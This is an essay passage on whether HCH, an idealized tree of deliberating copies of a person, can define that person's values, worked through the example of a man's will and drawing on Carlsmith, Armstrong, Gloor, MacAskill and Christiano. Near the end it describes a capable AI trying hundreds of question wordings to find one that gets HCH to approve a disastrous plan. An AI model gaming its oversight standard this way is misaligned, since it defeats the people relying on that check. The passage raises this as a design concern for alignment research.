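Before HCH can return a will, someone has to choose the wording, the time limit, the morning and the rule for combining answers, and has to do so without HCH's help. This gives critics an argument against defining Hugh's values by HCH:

1. A definition of Hugh's values has to fix what they are.
2. HCH fixes them only after someone has made choices that nothing about Hugh settles.
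3. So whoever makes those choices partly sets Hugh's values.

The strength of the objection depends on how much the choice of set-up can change HCH's answer. Suppose the sister gets between $450,000 and $600,000 under every set-up that anyone seriously proposes. The person who picks the set-up then controls at most $150,000, a quarter of the estate, and the objection doesn't apply to the rest. But if the choice of set-up could move the whole estate from the sister to the reserve, HCH's answer would reveal very little about Hugh.

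Arbitrary choices don't always spoil a definition. The length of the metre was an arbitrary choice, but anyone can convert a table's length from metres into feet. No such conversion exists between two set-ups that rank the same two wills in opposite orders. A defender of HCH therefore has to show either that some fact about Hugh determines which set-up to use, or that a definition of values can leave some questions open.

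### Looking for a privileged procedure

Carlsmith doubts that anything selects a single idealization procedure. He is discussing the view that something is valuable relative to a person because an idealized version of that person would value it, and defining Hugh's values by HCH is one form of this view. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" as a line in its code. Anyone can make Clippy smarter and then read the code to check that its goal is the same. Hugh has no such line of code. On this view, his values are whatever the procedure outputs, so nobody can choose a procedure by checking that it left his values unchanged.

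Perhaps one procedure is best regardless of what Hugh thinks of it. Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling candidate, since a fully informed Hugh wouldn't pay for care that his sister doesn't need. But full information mainly corrects mistakes about means, and conflicts between ends may remain. A fully informed being would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers a universe of tiny flowing mirrors to one full of happy puppies and can't explain why. This worry applies less to HCH, because every judgment in the tree comes from a Hugh with an ordinary brain, although the whole argument may be too much for any one Hugh to follow.

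Carlsmith also considers using whatever way of reasoning works best on questions with right answers. For HCH, this would mean testing many set-ups on sums and care fees and keeping the most accurate. Carlsmith asks why that set-up should have any authority over values, where there is no independent answer to get right. His doubt seems too strong for some settings. If fifteen-minute nodes regularly garble care fees, they will probably also garble reports about what Hugh owes his sister. But a set-up that mentions the sister first and one that mentions the reserve first might do equally well at sums, in which case accuracy wouldn't decide between them.

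Hugh could choose the set-up himself, using his current views. But he may be as torn about procedures as he is about the marsh. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. It is also unclear why Hugh's opinions about procedure should count for more than his opinions about his sister, when both are just attitudes he has. He could also choose badly. If his favourite procedure left the reserve nothing, he might take that as a reason to distrust the procedure, but under the definition he would be mistaken.

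Asking which set-up an idealized Hugh would choose is no better, for the same reason that asking an idealized Bob about his moral parliament wasn't. Carlsmith also looks for a mixture of actual and idealized attitudes but can't find a natural place to stop. If ten copies think for a thousand years, there is no obvious reason not to use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more copies to check the checkers.

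HCH partly answers that last question. When J = R[J], adding another layer of copies would change nothing, so we don't have to explain why the tree isn't one level deeper. But the equation takes the two days, the gigabyte and Hugh's mood as given, and it may have several solutions.

The claim that nothing about Hugh settles the choices is therefore slightly too strong. His attitudes rule out many set-ups, though they don't select a single one. For example, he would surely reject a set-up in which he starts drunk, or one that hides the price of the marsh.

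Carlsmith doesn't think that selecting one procedure would be enough anyway. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every procedure led to it. On this view, what a person would think under other conditions is one more fact for him to respond to, and some of his values don't exist until he chooses them. If so, even an HCH with exactly one answer wouldn't settle what Hugh values.

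### Can a process with known failures be the definition?

Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. We can find out what people value by watching what they choose, asking them, seeing what they regret, or running an explicit procedure such as coherent extrapolated volition. These methods roughly agree in everyday life. Armstrong compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature are almost interchangeable as measurements. They stop being interchangeable when the weather gets more varied. A powerful AI could move people into similarly unfamiliar situations, where the methods may disagree. Armstrong argues that deciding between them would then require a theory of what human values are.

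The methods also fail in ordinary situations. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, so their play didn't show the usual wish to win. People also pay to be frightened at the cinema. We mostly recognise these exceptions by intuition. Armstrong thinks that patching the methods with more human judgment, and then patching the patches, is a poor way to build a goal for an AI.

A reader objected that Christiano's indirect normativity consists of people in an ideal environment working out human values as best they can. The reader asked why their output wouldn't correlate with those values, and how anyone could hope to do better. Armstrong replied that social pressure could distort the process, or the people inside could become "very twisted" in ways we can't yet predict. He concluded that, since we already know how the process could fail, it can't be the definition of human values.

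The answer in the comments was that the people inside can know all this too. They can develop a theory of how deliberation goes wrong, quarantine parts of the process and examine them from outside. Any failure that someone can anticipate and fix by noticing it then won't occur. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself, and he didn't trust idealized versions of other people to think of them, at least not before they had changed themselves too much. Including many more people would help with that but would make social failure more likely. When asked why we are better placed than our successors, he said we understand the pressures on us better than those on simulated people, and agree more with our own values than with theirs. He would therefore settle questions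 about values early and leave technical problems for later.

HCH does fairly well on one of these points. Each node starts as Hugh is today, so it can't discover a problem "too late", after years of altering itself. Armstrong's list of failures could also go into the library that every node can consult. But every node has any blind spot that Hugh has now.

The exchange depends on what "fail" means. If HCH constitutes Hugh's values, then it hasn't failed even when a virus fills every answer with nonsense. Nearly everyone would say it had, which suggests that we hold HCH to another standard, however rough. The reply about repair is convincing for viruses and forgotten facts, but much weaker in cases like the discursive dilemma, where there is no error to repair and Hughs in different set-ups may resolve the conflict differently.

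### Betting on convergence

This indeterminacy would not matter much if most reasonable set-ups gave the same result. Christiano relied on a similar assumption in an online discussion of indirect normativity, where he said his approach was to let deliberation run until we expect it to have "converged adequately".

Some people would go further and argue that it is rational to act as if reflection converges. If it does, a person who sticks to his present convictions misses out on the values it converges to. If it doesn't, all the end points are equally valid, so he loses nothing by deferring to one of them. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, replied that this works only for people whose values are still under-defined. Someone with firm convictions can give up something he thinks worth fighting for in exchange for the fairly arbitrary result of one procedure.

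For example, suppose Hugh firmly believes that his sister's care needs full funding. He thinks there is a 30% chance that reasonable set-ups converge, in which case following HCH would be worth 10 points to him. If he loses nothing by following it when they don't converge, its expected value is 3 points. If he instead loses 5 points by giving up his conviction for an arbitrary result, its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5, or −0.5 points. Gloor suggests that such a person could defer to a conservative procedure that fills in what he hasn't decided while protecting what he has decided. If Hugh does this, he is using his present values to limit HCH, so HCH no longer defines all of them.

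The most detailed recent case against expecting convergence is in an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. It is part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series about how to make a surviving civilisation's future as good as possible. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have carried them far apart. In a footnote, they model views as points that drift at random on a plane, so the expected distance between two of them grows with the square root of time.

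In the example of the will, suppose each round of reflection randomly moves the sister's share up or down by about $1,000. Two Hughs who start with the same view will typically differ by about $14,000 after 100 rounds and, if we ignore the limits of the estate, by about $141,000 after 10,000. But if each round also moves both Hughs' views 10% of the way toward the same fixed point, the typical difference never exceeds about $3,200. So the random-walk model supports divergence only if nothing pulls the Hughs' views back toward a common point, and the two sides disagree about whether anything does.

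Moorhouse and MacAskill argue separately that people's idealized values would converge little, at least if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Ethics has many "free parameters". Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. The idealizing procedure has free parameters too. Someone has to decide how to resolve inconsistencies, how to weigh simplicity against intuition, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far a person may move from their starting point. An objectively correct procedure would settle all this, but they think believing in one is in tension with doubting objective moral facts.

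They ask whether different people would converge, which is harder to achieve than agreement between two set-ups of one man. Their standard is also very demanding, because they think only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value. Even a small disagreement about what is best could therefore lose most of it, whereas a similar disagreement between two Hughs might only move $10,000 from one bequest to another. Their argument is thus a serious problem for using HCH to score whole worlds, but a smaller one for using it to judge actions with local effects.

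Convergence wouldn't necessarily persuade Hugh either. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying a birthday present for a partner but who, after countless years of reflection, might no longer be able to justify giving the partner's interests any special weight. Knowing this, the person might still buy the present. Reflection could undermine Hugh's concern for his sister in the same way, and he might well decide that the reflective Hugh had lost something.

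MacAskill's companion essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that early choices could have permanent effects. People may become able to edit their own preferences, and some preferences would include a wish to keep them, such as "I want to obey my religious teacher, and I want to keep wanting this." MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. No node in HCH can edit Hugh in this way, though a message such as "put family first, and pass this on" could have a similar effect. Unlike history, HCH could run again from another morning, so Hugh could at least find out whether an early step changed the outcome.

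In a later question-and-answer session, *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse was less pessimistic than the essays might suggest. He discussed people who want whatever they would value after idealized reflection, and who expect the future to follow that reflection closely enough. He thought this hope less tenable than it first appears, but "not totally doomed". One reader asked why, if we'll probably miss the best future anyway, we shouldn't work on reliably moving to better places than the present one. On that view, HCH would be worth consulting if it improved on the will Hugh would write today, even if another set-up would have improved the will differently.

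*Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) concerns whether reflection has anything to converge on. The AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models learned a natural concept of the good instead of merely mirroring human values. If he is right, this concept might provide the pull that the random walk lacks. His interlocutor sees nothing that would provide it and says models asked about good policies give contradictory answers that are "super prompt-dependent". Davidad says he regained his confidence by talking to language models about the question, but his interlocutor thinks that what people draw out of models closely reflects their own psychology. The rewording experiments give the interlocutor some support, but a model can understand a concept and still apply it unreliably, which is how davidad describes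 current models.

### Tolerating vagueness

Even if the set-ups don't fully converge, they may still agree on clear cases. Carlsmith points out that some people are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they could. If nearly all of them reject a way of life, he can treat it as a mistake without deciding which of them has the final say.

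This suggests defining Hugh's values as whatever nearly all acceptable set-ups agree on, rather than relying on one set-up. But that definition can commit Hugh to inconsistent judgments. Suppose there are twenty judgments about the will, and a different 5% of set-ups rejects each one. Each judgment then has 95% support, but every set-up rejects one of the twenty, so all the set-ups agree that at least one is wrong. With a 95% threshold, Hugh would accept all twenty judgments and also accept that one of them is false.

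Requiring every acceptable set-up to agree avoids this. If each set-up's answers are consistent, the judgments common to all of them are consistent too. But a single odd set-up can remove a judgment from Hugh's values, so it matters a great deal which set-ups count as acceptable. If they include one in which Hugh has just quarrelled with his sister, even "she should get some care" might be excluded.

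Such a definition can still be useful. If the sister gets at least $450,000 under every acceptable set-up, giving her at least that much counts as Hugh's view. The indeterminacy about the other $150,000 is more serious than indeterminacy about who is bald usually is, because a good deal depends on whether the reserve gets the marsh.

### When Hugh himself is unsettled

One could also argue that a definition of Hugh's values need not fix everything, and that a faithful one would leave open the questions he hasn't settled. If Hugh has never decided what he owes the reserve, a definition that always gave "$137,250" would be wrong about him because it would attribute to him a definite view he doesn't hold.

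Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* distinguishes being uncertain about what one would value after reflection from having under-defined values, whether deliberately or by accident. HCH could resolve the uncertainty, but it shouldn't define under-defined values further without Hugh noticing that he is making a decision.

This defence doesn't rescue HCH in its usual form. With every setting fixed, HCH may return "$150,000 for the reserve" every time, even if Hugh has no view on the matter. That also misrepresents him, and voting inside the tree makes it more likely. The defence instead supports looking at the answers from a range of set-ups. Even then, it works only if the spread in those answers comes from Hugh, and a badly designed procedure can produce a spread by itself. Besides checking whether more information would narrow the spread, there are three ways to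 test where it comes from. The first is to compare HCH's answers with Hugh's life. If he has paid his sister's bills for ten years without hesitation and HCH splits 60–40 on whether to pay them, the procedure is more likely to be the cause. Reflection might have given him a real doubt, though, so he should read the arguments before deciding. The second is to relax the limits on messages. If the spread shrinks when they grow from a paragraph to a gigabyte, some of it probably came from what the paragraphs left out. The third is to replace Hugh at every node with a program like Clippy that has fixed, known preferences about wills, under the same limits on time and messages. If its answers change with the decomposition, the procedure is responsible.

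The last of these seems the most promising, because it doesn't require knowing Hugh's values in advance. It could show that a certain way of splitting questions distorts even perfectly definite preferences. But some of the remaining disagreement might still come from the procedure rather than from Hugh's values, because Hugh may react to a procedure in ways the program doesn't.

After such tests, Hugh could compare the competing wills and the reasoning behind each. If he finds no mistake and could live with either, it seems right to call his values unsettled. But this judgment may also depend on the morning he makes it, so we can never fully separate what is unsettled in Hugh's values from what the procedure introduces.

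### Defining, informing and training

How much indeterminacy HCH can tolerate depends on what someone wants it for.

If HCH is supposed to constitute Hugh's values, it can tolerate very little indeterminacy. Indeterminacy defeats the claim that one chosen set-up defines his values completely, because another set-up that Hugh would accept just as readily could give him different values. Only the weaker claim that HCH defines the part of his values on which acceptable set-ups agree is still defensible, and even that needs a reply to Carlsmith's point that Hugh may refuse to defer to HCH.

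To be evidence about Hugh's values, HCH only has to be more likely to return an answer when that answer is true of him than when it isn't. Suppose Hugh has a settled view on whether the reserve should get something. If HCH returns "yes" 80% of the time when he thinks it should and 30% of the time when he thinks it shouldn't, a single "yes" raises the probability that he thinks it should from 50% to about 73%. Runs from different set-ups usually add more evidence than repeats of the same one. Someone who uses HCH this way can't also define Hugh's values as whatever it returns, but they can treat its answers as evidence of what he would endorse after seeing the arguments. Carlsmith's suggestion that idealized selves are "candidate advisors" fits this role well.

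When HCH is used as a standard for training AI, its answers need to be reliably good, but they may not need to be the same under every set-up. In the essay that introduced the equation J = R[J], Christiano said he was happy to settle for "a very good answer, rather than the best one". A very good machine could then help design a better one. If two set-ups recommend different but very good plans, it may hardly matter which one the AI learns to follow, although early differences could persist if each machine helps design the next.

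Bad answers matter more here than when HCH serves as evidence, because a capable AI might search for them. Suppose each wording of a question independently has a 1% chance of leading HCH to approve a disastrous plan. Someone who picks one wording at random is fairly safe, but an AI that can try 300 wordings and submit the most favourable has a 95% chance of finding one that gets the plan approved. So a training standard can allow many acceptable answers, but it must exclude terrible ones under every set-up the AI can influence.

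Christiano's later work also put less emphasis on a precise definition. His 2012 version aimed to give code that would output the value of any outcome if it ran for an extremely long time. He replaced it in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. He told a reader who asked why that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser worry was that the hypothetical people in it were so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The new version relies on what people living in the real world, with an AI defending them, would want for their own future, which an AI should find easier to work out. Those people can pass the decision on to later people like themselves.

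Indeterminacy wasn't among the reasons Christiano gave, and the new version doesn't remove it, since who is at the end of the chain still depends on the path that leads there. He did recognise a related difficulty. People who come to regret part of their past may not want to report it, because the AI might then choose a different past in which they never exist. He thought many other definitions of values had worse versions of such problems, or avoided them only by being vague about what "values" means.

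Some recent proposals for training AI don't rely on a single idealized answer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values don't define a unique, unchanging target, and treats alignment as a testable relation between a system and a specified target. Choosing the target is then a normative problem, separate from finding out what people want and from keeping up as the target changes. A fully specified HCH set-up could be such a target, as long as nobody claimed that Hugh's values determined the choice of set-up. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to support human flourishing without assuming that it can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

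*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even an idealized human wish couldn't override. People can check accuracy and competence today, unlike the output of a vast deliberation. Above the floor, the paper leaves room for different values. An AI that met this standard would have to get the care fees right and tell Hugh that the marsh is for sale. It could then show him the two wills that HCH can't decide between and let him choose.
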